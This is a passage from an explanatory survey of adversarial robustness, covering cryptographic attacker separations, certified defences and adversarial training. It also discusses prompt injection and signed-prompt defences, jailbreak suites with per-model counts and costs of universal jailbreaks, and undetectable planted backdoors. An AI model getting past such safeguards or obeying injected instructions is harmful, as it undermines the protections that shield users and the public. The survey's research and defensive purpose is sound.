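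To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy of the signature, which takes more flips than the budget allows. An error-correcting code protects the message, because corrupting it would spoil all the copies at once. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature but has to forge it, so a bounded attacker has a negligible chance of success. An unbounded attacker can overwrite one copy with a valid signature and succeeds on every input labelled 0. Those are half of the inputs, so the classifier becomes no more accurate than random guessing.

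This separates the two kinds of attacker even more sharply than the first construction does, but its only task is checking signatures, so it can't wrap an existing task as the first construction can. It also needs longer inputs. With 512-bit signatures, surviving 600 flips takes 601 copies, or about 308,000 bits.

Both results concern particular classifiers, so a better classifier for the same task might have no adversarial examples at all. This is likely for natural images, since a few altered pixels don't fool people. Garg and colleagues address this by applying their first construction to a task for which no efficient learner can find an unconditionally robust classifier. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) studied tasks of this kind. For the resulting task, an unbounded attacker can almost always fool any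 classifier that an efficient learner could produce, yet one exists that resists bounded attackers.

### Without hard problems there is no gap

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose unbounded attackers beat a learning algorithm noticeably more often than bounded attackers do with the same budget, and one can efficiently draw examples and check distances. Then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average. More precisely, there is an efficient way to generate puzzles that almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms have only a negligible chance of finding one.

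The proof turns the attack game into a puzzle in which a solver receives a trained classifier and a drawn example and must find an input within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. A standard technique rewrites the puzzle as a logical formula, and any assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula encodes an adversarial example. Suppose that adversarial examples exist for 39 per cent of inputs but efficient attackers find them for only 35 per cent. The formulas are then only slightly hard, because 39 per cent have solutions and efficient algorithms solve at most 35 per cent. The proof therefore bundles many formulas together and requires solutions to 37 per cent of them. Almost every bundle has enough solvable formulas, but an efficient solver fails noticeably often. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once makes the solver's chance of success negligible.

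Proving without assumptions that a real image classifier is safe only because the attacker's time is limited would also prove that P differs from NP, a major open problem in mathematics. A guarantee of this kind therefore has to assume that some problem is hard to solve. This does not show that such a classifier would yield useful cryptography. In most cryptographic schemes, whoever creates the puzzle also knows the solution, such as the two prime factors of a large number, but here the challenger does not know an adversarial example. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between attackers with limited and unlimited time implies that one-way functions exist.

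### What the signature protects

The construction does well on most of the checklist from the previous section. The game is explicit, forging signatures is a respected problem unrelated to classifiers, the reduction is tight, and the designer can lengthen the keys or change the signature scheme if needed. It does badly on the first item, describing the system people actually run, because real photographs don't come with their own verification keys.

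The signature also doesn't improve the classifier itself. Flipping 50 bits still fools it, and the signature check only stops the attacker from delivering the altered image. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, an uncompromised camera will photograph the stickers too and sign the picture, so the picture will pass the check and the classifier will still get it wrong.

An attacker who writes the input from scratch has an even easier task, because every input carries its own key, so anyone can create a key pair and sign whatever they like. The designer can prevent this by returning to the first attempt, with a single signing key that only a trusted camera holds. The perturbation budget then becomes unnecessary, because any change to a signed image makes the signature invalid. But this is ordinary message authentication, which would protect any program that receives the images, whether or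 not it uses machine learning. It helps when the attacker sits between a trusted source and the model. It does not help a public chatbot, which must answer text from strangers, because a signature shows only who sent the text, not whether it is a jailbreak.

Recent work on language models has the same limit. Applications often combine their own instructions with text from web pages or uploaded documents, and attackers hide instructions in that text (prompt injection). *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) attaches a signed label to each part of the prompt that states whether the model should trust it. A gateway rejects forged labels before the prompt reaches the model. In 300 tests on models from two providers, the success rate of injections fell from 86.7 per cent to zero. The signature guarantees that an attacker cannot forge a "trusted" label, but there is no comparable guarantee that the model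 will obey an "untrusted" one. Current models follow the labels only because the prompt instructs them to, and the tests did not cover attacks that try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) also uses cryptography to record where each part of a prompt came from, and reports detecting every attack in a test covering six categories.

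A more technical weakness is that the signatures are short. To make the gap between the two kinds of attacker as wide as possible, Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length grows only as a power of $\log n$, so an attacker can try all of them in quasi-polynomial time. If the length is $(\log_2 n)^2$, for instance, there are $n^{\log_2 n}$ possible signatures. This number eventually exceeds every polynomial, so the theorem holds, but it grows far more slowly than $2^n$. At $n=6{,}000$, such a signature has about 158 bits, and doubling $n$ adds only 26. Signatures this short also require a stronger assumption than usual, that there are one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

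This weakness affects the headline claim more than the defence. The proof that bounded attackers fail works for signatures of any length. Short signatures matter only for showing that an unbounded attacker can succeed with very few flips, and a designer who wants protection has no reason to make that easy. The gap between bounded and unbounded attackers still exists in the example, even though its 512-bit signature is not short in this sense.

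### An existence proof and what came after

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is artificial. They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a classifier on any task, and that they set out to show such tasks exist. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the approach impossible in principle, but it gives much less reason to expect success with photographs, because all the hardness comes from the signature and none from the images. They also cite a proof that efficient attackers can find adversarial examples with relatively few changes when the parts of an input are independent. They list natural tasks such as image classification as an open question.

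*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest so far to a natural task. It studies embeddings, which turn an image or a text into a shorter list of numbers so that similar items end up close together. In *Cryptography and AI*, a talk about this and related work, Vaikuntanathan gives the example of NeuralHash, Apple's 2021 system for comparing photographs on a phone with a database of forbidden ones. Someone who could construct an innocent picture with nearly the same embedding as a forbidden one could use it to frame the phone's owner.

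One of the simplest embeddings multiplies an input of $n$ numbers by a random matrix $A$ with only $m$ rows. If somebody chooses the inputs before seeing $A$, the distances between them almost certainly survive. Someone who knows $A$ can solve a system of linear equations to find an $x$ with $Ax=0$, and any two inputs that differ by $x$ then have identical embeddings. Bogdanov and colleagues block this attack by allowing only whole numbers of limited size, as in a digital image. The attacker then has to find an $x$ with entries between $-B$ and $B$ that $A$ shrinks by an unusual amount. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest ratio of new length to old length that exists, and the smallest that known efficient methods can find, are

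$$\kappa_{\text{exist}}\approx(2B+1)^{-n/m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\kappa_{\text{found}}\approx\frac1B\sqrt{\frac mn}.$$

When $B=1$ and the embedding outputs a tenth as many numbers as it takes in, it shrinks some inputs by a factor of about 59,000, but the known methods find only inputs that it shrinks by a factor of about three. Garg and colleagues were looking for this kind of gap, and here it occurs in a tool that people use for other reasons, with no signature added.

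The evidence that the gap is real is weaker than the evidence behind established cryptography. Bogdanov and colleagues rule out a class of algorithms that fix the entries of $x$ one at a time. They also give a reduction from standard lattice problems, but it applies only when the attacker has to shrink $x$ by a factor of more than about $B\sqrt n$. With that factor, their formula for how far an attacker can distort distances gives a bound larger than the largest possible distortion, so the guarantee isn't useful. A useful one needs a new conjecture that no efficient method does much better than the known ones. Vaikuntanathan acknowledges that the standard assumptions, even those about lattices, are not enough, and invites people to try to break the new one. After SIKE was broken, a conjecture this new deserves caution, particularly since it comes close to restating that the embedding is secure.

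Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees little for real images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If the embedding compresses these tenfold, a bounded attacker may still be able to distort distances by a factor of about 2,500, where the largest possible distortion is about 14,000. Whoever generates the matrix must also be honest, because they could use a method Vaikuntanathan describes to plant a hidden solution that nobody else can detect. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of whether two pictures show similar things. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest first applying a different embedding that turns similarity of meaning into ordinary distance and has no collisions of its own, but they do not know how to build one.

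Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, drop the perturbation budget altogether. The attacker can write any input from scratch, and the defender can flag suspicious inputs. They prove, with no hardness assumption, that every classification task a learner can master with enough resources to spare has at least one of two things. One is a single attack of size about $S$ that fools every defender smaller than about $\sqrt S$. The other is a defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker smaller than about $\sqrt S$.

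Even in the good case, the defender needs far more computation than the attacker. A defence that takes $2^{80}$ operations would be safe against attackers limited to about $2^{40}$, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. In encryption, the defender has the advantage. The notion of safety is also weak. With one choice of parameters, the defence may get a quarter of the attacker's inputs wrong, and even more if it flags them at a rate that differs from the normal rate by 0.00005. Particular tasks may allow much better defences, but the general theorem does not show which tasks have a defence at all.

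All of these results rely on a precise definition of failure, such as a wrong label or a distorted distance. Nobody has a comparable definition for a language model that is supposed to refuse harmful requests. Vaikuntanathan lists several successful attacks on the filters that guard such models and concedes that cryptographers still have no definition of alignment. A reduction has to start from an attacker who wins a game, so it can't be written for alignment until someone defines what counts as winning.

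## The case for guarantees that hold against every attacker

Some researchers want safety guarantees that don't depend on what the attacker can compute, because a problem thought to be hard can turn out to be easy, as SIKE's did. If no harmful input exists within the threat model, no attacker can find one there, however capable.

Wong and Kolter (2017) argued for guarantees against every attacker in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, after a series of defences had failed. They wrote that distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs, "was effective at preventing adversarial examples until it was not". They wanted classifiers that provably withstand small changes to their inputs "even if the attacker is given full knowledge of the classifier". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via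 Randomized Smoothing* that when a defence withstands testing, this usually shows only that "a specific attack was unable to find any" adversarial examples.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to AI systems in general. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. However long the testing, "an adversary could be more competent at finding dangerous inputs". In the extreme case, whoever trained the model may have planted a backdoor that testers can't feasibly detect without knowing its trigger. Above some level of risk, Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to show that a system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the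 failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Theory would matter even more for AI systems, if it can be developed, because attackers search for the inputs that make them fail.

### Randomized smoothing

Guarantees of this kind are possible for image classifiers. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a classifier $g$ that comes with certificates. To label an image $x$, $g$ adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs $f$ on the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the label that $f$ gave most often. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The certificates use the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

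Suppose that there are two labels, A and B, and that $f$ answers A on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than a half. The attacker moves the image by $\delta$, a change of length $\|\delta\|$. Cohen and colleagues work out how long $\delta$ can be before B might win the vote, assuming nothing else about $f$:

1. The noisy copies of $x$ and of $x+\delta$ form two overlapping clouds. Let $t$ be how far a point lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is $\exp\!\big((t\|\delta\|-\|\delta\|^2/2)/\sigma^2\big)$, which depends only on $t$ and grows with it.
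2. The worst possible $f$ gives A a share $p$ of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. It therefore answers A wherever that ratio is smallest, which means at every point where $t$ is below some threshold.
3. In the first cloud, $t$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the threshold is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Here $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.
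4. In the second cloud, $t$ has mean $\|\delta\|$, so A's share falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$.
5. A still wins if this share is above a half, which is true whenever $\|\delta\|$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With more than two labels, the formula still works if $p$ is a lower bound on the top label's share, because the other labels together have at most $1-p$. When $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$ for $p=0.9$ and $0.5\times2.33=1.16$ for $p=0.99$.

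In the running example, an attacker who repaints one pixel changes three colour values by at most 1 each, which is an ℓ2 distance of at most $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. A certificate with $\sigma=0.5$ covers all 17 billion one-pixel variants, without anyone having to test them, if the top label has at least 99.97 per cent of the votes.

The derivation uses only the length of $\delta$ from the attacker and only $p$ from the network. That is why smoothing worked on large networks when other certificates did not. In 2019 it was the only certified defence known to work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

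Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from the votes. This limits the radius. If all $n$ votes agree, the most one can claim at error level $\alpha$ is $p\ge\alpha^{1/n}$, because a label with a smaller share would win every vote with probability below $\alpha$. For 100,000 unanimous votes and $\alpha=0.001$, this gives

$$p\ge 0.001^{1/100000}\approx0.99993,\qquad R\approx3.81\,\sigma.$$

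Even a classifier that gives every image the same answer, and so can't be fooled, gets no larger certificate than this. A million votes raise the limit only to about $4.35\,\sigma$. Adding more noise also raises the limit, but too much noise obscures the image.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. This chance comes from the defender's sampling, and a cleverer attacker can't increase it as long as the random numbers and the arithmetic behave as the proof assumes. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.15 seconds to label it using 100 votes without a certificate.

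### Exact verification

Most of the leading exact verifiers work by bounding and splitting. For example, suppose a toy network has an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$. The label stays the same as long as the margin $1.5-h_1-h_2$ is positive.

Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that treats them separately finds only that the margin is at least −0.5, which is too low to prove the label safe. The verifier then splits the problem by the sign of $x$. If $x$ is positive or zero, $h_2$ is 0, and if $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the label is safe for every input.

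Exact verification of a network with $k$ units that could be either on or off may require checking up to $2^k$ cases. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that exact verification is NP-complete for common networks of this type, so probably no method avoids such growth in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are usually what *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls sound but incomplete, meaning that they never certify an unsafe input but fail to certify some safe ones.

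In cryptography the attacker has to solve a hard problem, whereas in verification the defender does, but only once for each input. After that, faster computers and new ideas don't help an attacker who stays within the budget. But if the verifier runs out of time, the defender has no guarantee.

An annual competition measures verifiers' progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is weak evidence about models in general use, because many of the problems involve small networks with few inputs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months, so AI progress is helping verifiers as well as attackers.

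Verifiers leave more cases undecided on harder problems. One benchmark in the competition report uses six classifiers trained to be easy to certify, each tested on 10,000 images. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images and differ mainly in width. When the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 2/255, the verifier certified correct labels on 66.0 per cent of images for the narrower network and left 6.6 per cent undecided. For the wider one it certified 60.3 per cent and left 14.3 per cent undecided. The narrower network could therefore be safe on anywhere from 66.0 to 72.6 per cent of images and the wider one on anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, so these results don't show which is more robust.

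### What current models can certify

A cheaper method is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the vector of scores by more than $L$ times that distance. The certified ℓ2 radius is then

$$\frac{\text{top score}-\text{second score}}{L\sqrt2}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ is there because a change to the input can lower the top score while raising the second. If $L=1$ and the top score leads by 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network, with no voting and no chance of sampling error. It is hard to train a network that has a small $L$ and still classifies well. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to two billion parameters by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching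 them.

Smoothing has improved as well. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a second network to remove most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. They then train the classifier on the denoiser's most confusing errors. The table gives the share of test images that each model labels correctly with a certificate, and its accuracy on unaltered images.

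| Source | Images | Budget | Certified | Unaltered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 37% | 57% | Smoothing |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 64% | 79% | Smoothing |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Lipschitz |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Lipschitz |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Lipschitz |
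| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.0% | 83.5% | Exact |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.5% | 57.2% | Exact |

The 64 per cent figure comes from only 100 photographs, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Even so, it is far above the 2019 figure and almost three times the Lipschitz network's figure at the same radius. Certificates free of sampling error therefore still come with much lower accuracy.

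Figures for different distances can't be compared directly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, but it uses the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes. It also calculates the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network, and such a result applies to the real network only if the approximation is good enough.

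The two-billion-parameter network of Hu and colleagues is the largest of these models with certificates free of sampling error. Ordinary networks, which are not designed for certification, are harder to certify. The largest in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also computes bounds for VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons, but these bounds give a certificate only if they are tight enough to rule out every other label.

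Language models lag further behind. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text can alter the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For one small size of change, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. Its bounds include a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing, so its certificates are not proofs. With a smaller factor, the method had certified 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were false.

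### Refusing to answer

A certificate is also useful after an attack. Suppose an image arrives that may have been altered, and no change within the budget alters its label. If the alteration was within the budget, the original image must have the same label. So if a classifier answers only when it can certify the image, no attack within the budget can change the label it gives. Wong and Kolter describe this as detecting every adversarial example, with some false alarms. With the narrower CIFAR-10 network from the competition, up to 34 per cent of unaltered images would be false alarms and get no answer.

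Attackers can also cause refusals on purpose. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring a smoothed classifier's vote close to a tie, which makes it abstain.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop the perturbation budget and let the attacker submit any input. To see how a guarantee is still possible, suppose a machine is safe whenever its temperature lies between two unknown limits, and a learner has 1,000 temperatures labelled safe or unsafe. If there are examples on both sides of each limit, the only doubtful temperatures are in the two gaps between neighbouring safe and unsafe examples. A learner that refuses to answer in those gaps is never wrong, whatever temperatures an attacker picks, and it refuses only about 0.4 per cent of ordinary inputs.

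But if all 1,000 examples are unsafe, a tiny safe range could lie at any temperature the learner has not seen. To avoid every error, the learner would have to refuse almost everything. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the learner a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers, and by guaranteeing few errors on the batch instead of none. The guarantee holds even if an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the classifier chose the inputs. The learner also refuses few inputs of the kind it trained on.

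The theorem sets no such limit on refusals for other inputs, so an honest user with an unusual request may get no answer. Waiting for a batch doesn't suit a chatbot either. The theorem also requires a class of rules with limited VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the rules can label inputs. A more flexible class needs more training examples for the guarantee to hold. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, which is often in the millions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the running example. The later defence by Gluch and colleagues works only against attackers of limited size.

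### The ball and the sticker

Critics usually object that certificates guarantee the wrong thing. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more protection than they get.

The ℓ2 radius of 1 in the table shows how little a certificate may cover. An attacker with that budget can turn one colour value of one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 values by about 8 levels out of 255. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, the budget allows a change of less than one level per value. A white sticker covering 20 by 20 black pixels changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 35. To certify against it with 100,000 votes, smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of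 about 9, which is nine times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything in that much noise, so better training won't make it possible to certify against the sticker this way.

Brau and colleagues add that a certificate shows only that a label is stable. A classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign can have a large certified radius for the wrong label. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but measuring it requires a test set with known answers, and new images from a camera don't come with them.

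Certified-robustness researchers have two replies, and the more modest is that a narrow guarantee is still worth having if it is permanent. Defenders who have a proof covering small changes to an input never need to retest against new ways of making them, and can concentrate on attacks the proof doesn't cover, such as stickers.

The ambitious reply is to verify something closer to what people care about, and this already works for small control systems. The competition includes 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has only five inputs describing the situation in the air, and the verifier checks its advice over whole ranges of situations. In another set of problems, with two to six variables each, the verifier checks whether a controller stays safe everywhere in its operating range. In these cases the proof covers the region engineers worry about, so the objection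 is much weaker.

It regains that force when the input is an image or a text. One benchmark replaces pixel changes with camera movements, which is more realistic, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generate paraphrases of a sentence and turn each into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must show that every point in the smallest box containing those lists gets the same label. The box covers the generated paraphrases and many points that correspond to no sentence, but an attacker's paraphrase may fall outside it.

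### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to prove that what an AI system does in the world is acceptable, rather than certify its behavior on a ball of inputs. Their scheme has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

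If this worked, it would answer the objection about stickers, because the specification could forbid driving through a junction without stopping, whatever made the car misread the sign. But the proof would hold only as far as the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. For a car, that includes anything a person might stick on a sign, and for a system that talks to people, it includes how they will react to what it tells them. Nobody can describe those reactions nearly as precisely as a collision-avoidance problem. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm is also hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

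They also accept guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. Where no proof is available, they allow an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm that becomes reliable as the verifier does more computation. This weaker guarantee is more practical, but until the estimate is reliable, an attacker who searches harder than the verifier did may find a failure that the verifier missed.

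## The case for defending against the attacks people can actually run

Many people who defend AI systems try to make attacks take more time, effort or money than they are worth, rather than relying on a computationally hard problem or a proof. Most physical security works this way. Testing laboratories rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes a skilled person with good tools would need to break in. Someone with an hour can open a safe rated for 30 minutes, but the safe still protects its contents if a guard checks it every 20 minutes.

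By the same reasoning, a model that resists every known attack people can actually run is better than one that doesn't, even if some undiscovered attack would defeat both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the company instead tries to make jailbreaks "either narrow ... or very expensive to produce".

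### Training against the strongest available attack

For image classifiers, the best-known version of this approach is the training method of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss $L$ low on average, where the loss measures how badly the network does on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ in the set $S$ of changes that the budget allows:

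$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

A network that made the inner maximum small enough for every image would have an unconditional guarantee, because the maximum covers every permitted change. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network in the middle of training, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

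Here $\alpha$ is the change to each pixel value in one step, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget. The training loop attacks a batch of images, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When attacks were allowed to change the image a lot, networks trained against a single big gradient step learned to resist that step but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large, since small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every image the same label.

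On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, the resulting network labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 45.8 per cent of images altered by a 20-step attack. The exactly verified network in the previous section labelled 57.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and was certified to label 35.5 per cent correctly under any attack within the same limit. Training against attacks gave much better accuracy on unaltered images, but a stronger attack could lower the 45.8 per cent figure.

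### What 100,000 restarts show

Mądry and colleagues wanted a network trained this way to also resist attacks it had not trained against. Their evidence that it would came from the 100,000 restarts mentioned earlier, run around each of five test images. The runs ended at altered images that were far apart but had nearly the same loss.

A first-order attack follows gradients to increase the network's loss until it reaches a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss. If almost all the maxima within reach have about the same loss, the attacker's choice of gradient method makes little difference. A network that resists projected gradient descent should then resist every first-order attack.

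The experiment does make it unlikely that many random starts lead to a much higher loss. If more than 0.003 per cent of them did, 100,000 restarts would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of including one. But with this many dimensions, even a wide region can contain almost none of the random starting points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a region that spans 99 per cent of the permitted range of each value fills only

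$$0.99^{3072}\approx 4\times10^{-14}$$

of the whole space. If every start in that region led to a much more damaging change, the restarts would almost certainly have missed it. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, and argue only that first-order methods have trouble finding them.

Mądry and colleagues compare their first-order attacker with the polynomial-time attacker of cryptography, but the two guarantees have very different support. No reduction from a hard problem supports their conjecture that first-order attackers can't do much better than projected gradient descent, so an attacker who did would disprove the conjecture without solving a hard problem. The conjecture does allow a public challenge, and they published their code and invited attacks. But the challenge tests the network's robustness, so this is close to the circular case Naor described,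 in which the assumption is the security claim itself.

The first-order class also restricts the information attackers use, not their time. It includes a gradient search that runs for a century but excludes an exact verifier, which reads the weights and splits the problem into cases, even if the verifier finds an adversarial example in a minute. Defenders also have no equivalent of key length in cryptography, which can be increased to make attacks much harder with little extra work for the defender. Enlarging the network increases the computation needed for each step of the attack, but it increases the defender's computation by about as much.

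### Standard suites of attacks

Because the conjecture covers only one family of algorithms, Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks against a suite of attacks. A standard suite fixes the attacks and their settings so that people can compare models, and the result that matters is the accuracy under the strongest attack. The settings can change this result noticeably. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network kept 93.2 per cent accuracy against one run of 40 steps, but 89.3 per cent against 20 runs of 100 steps, which take 50 times as much computation.

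A suite of attacks can also be used to estimate how much it costs to attack a language model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

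| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert attempts | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These prices depend heavily on who is attacking. Against Gemini, 46 per cent of the combinations chosen by experts were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8 per cent of the random ones. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has the toolkit.

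The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because even if a thousand randomly chosen combinations all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The suite also leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's answers, which a determined person would try. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that somebody did find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues present their suite as a minimum standard, which can show that a model is easy to attack but not that it is secure.

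### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A price or a number of hours doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release. To show this, some developers want a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published guidance on gathering the evidence. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks developers to state which attackers their safeguards must stop, list the safeguards, document how well they work, plan regular reassessments, and judge whether all this is enough.

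In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe an example with a novice attacker who has less than $30,000. Their hypothetical developer pays a red team, people who try to break the safeguards, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests the model has answered for each member after a given number of hours. Members should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for and should not own shares in the company.

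Someone also has to decide what counts as an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts an answer if it scores at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, and it classifies an attack that gets such answers to more than five of eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability. Testers report their own development time.

Clymer and colleagues then convert hours into expected damage. Let $a$ be the number of misuse attempts a year, $D$ the damage from each success, $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long people keep trying. The expected damage per year is

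$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Experts estimate $p$ for a world without the AI assistant and for a world in which the assistant answers everything. The safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If misusers can make use of $Q$ answers a month, then $r$ answers take $r/Q$ months with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes a further $E(r)$ months, misusers make the same progress but reach it later:

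$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{unprotected}}(r/Q).$$

The risk that the assistant adds is $R$ with the safeguarded assistant minus $R$ with no assistant.

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt something that would do $100 million of damage, and that they keep trying for three months on average. Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and 1 percentage point with an unprotected assistant. A month of work is 150 hours and requires 30 answers from the assistant. The red team spent 15 hours on evasion for each answer, so 30 answers take 450 extra hours, or three extra months. With a protected assistant, the same work therefore takes four times as long, and each month adds only 0.25 percentage points.

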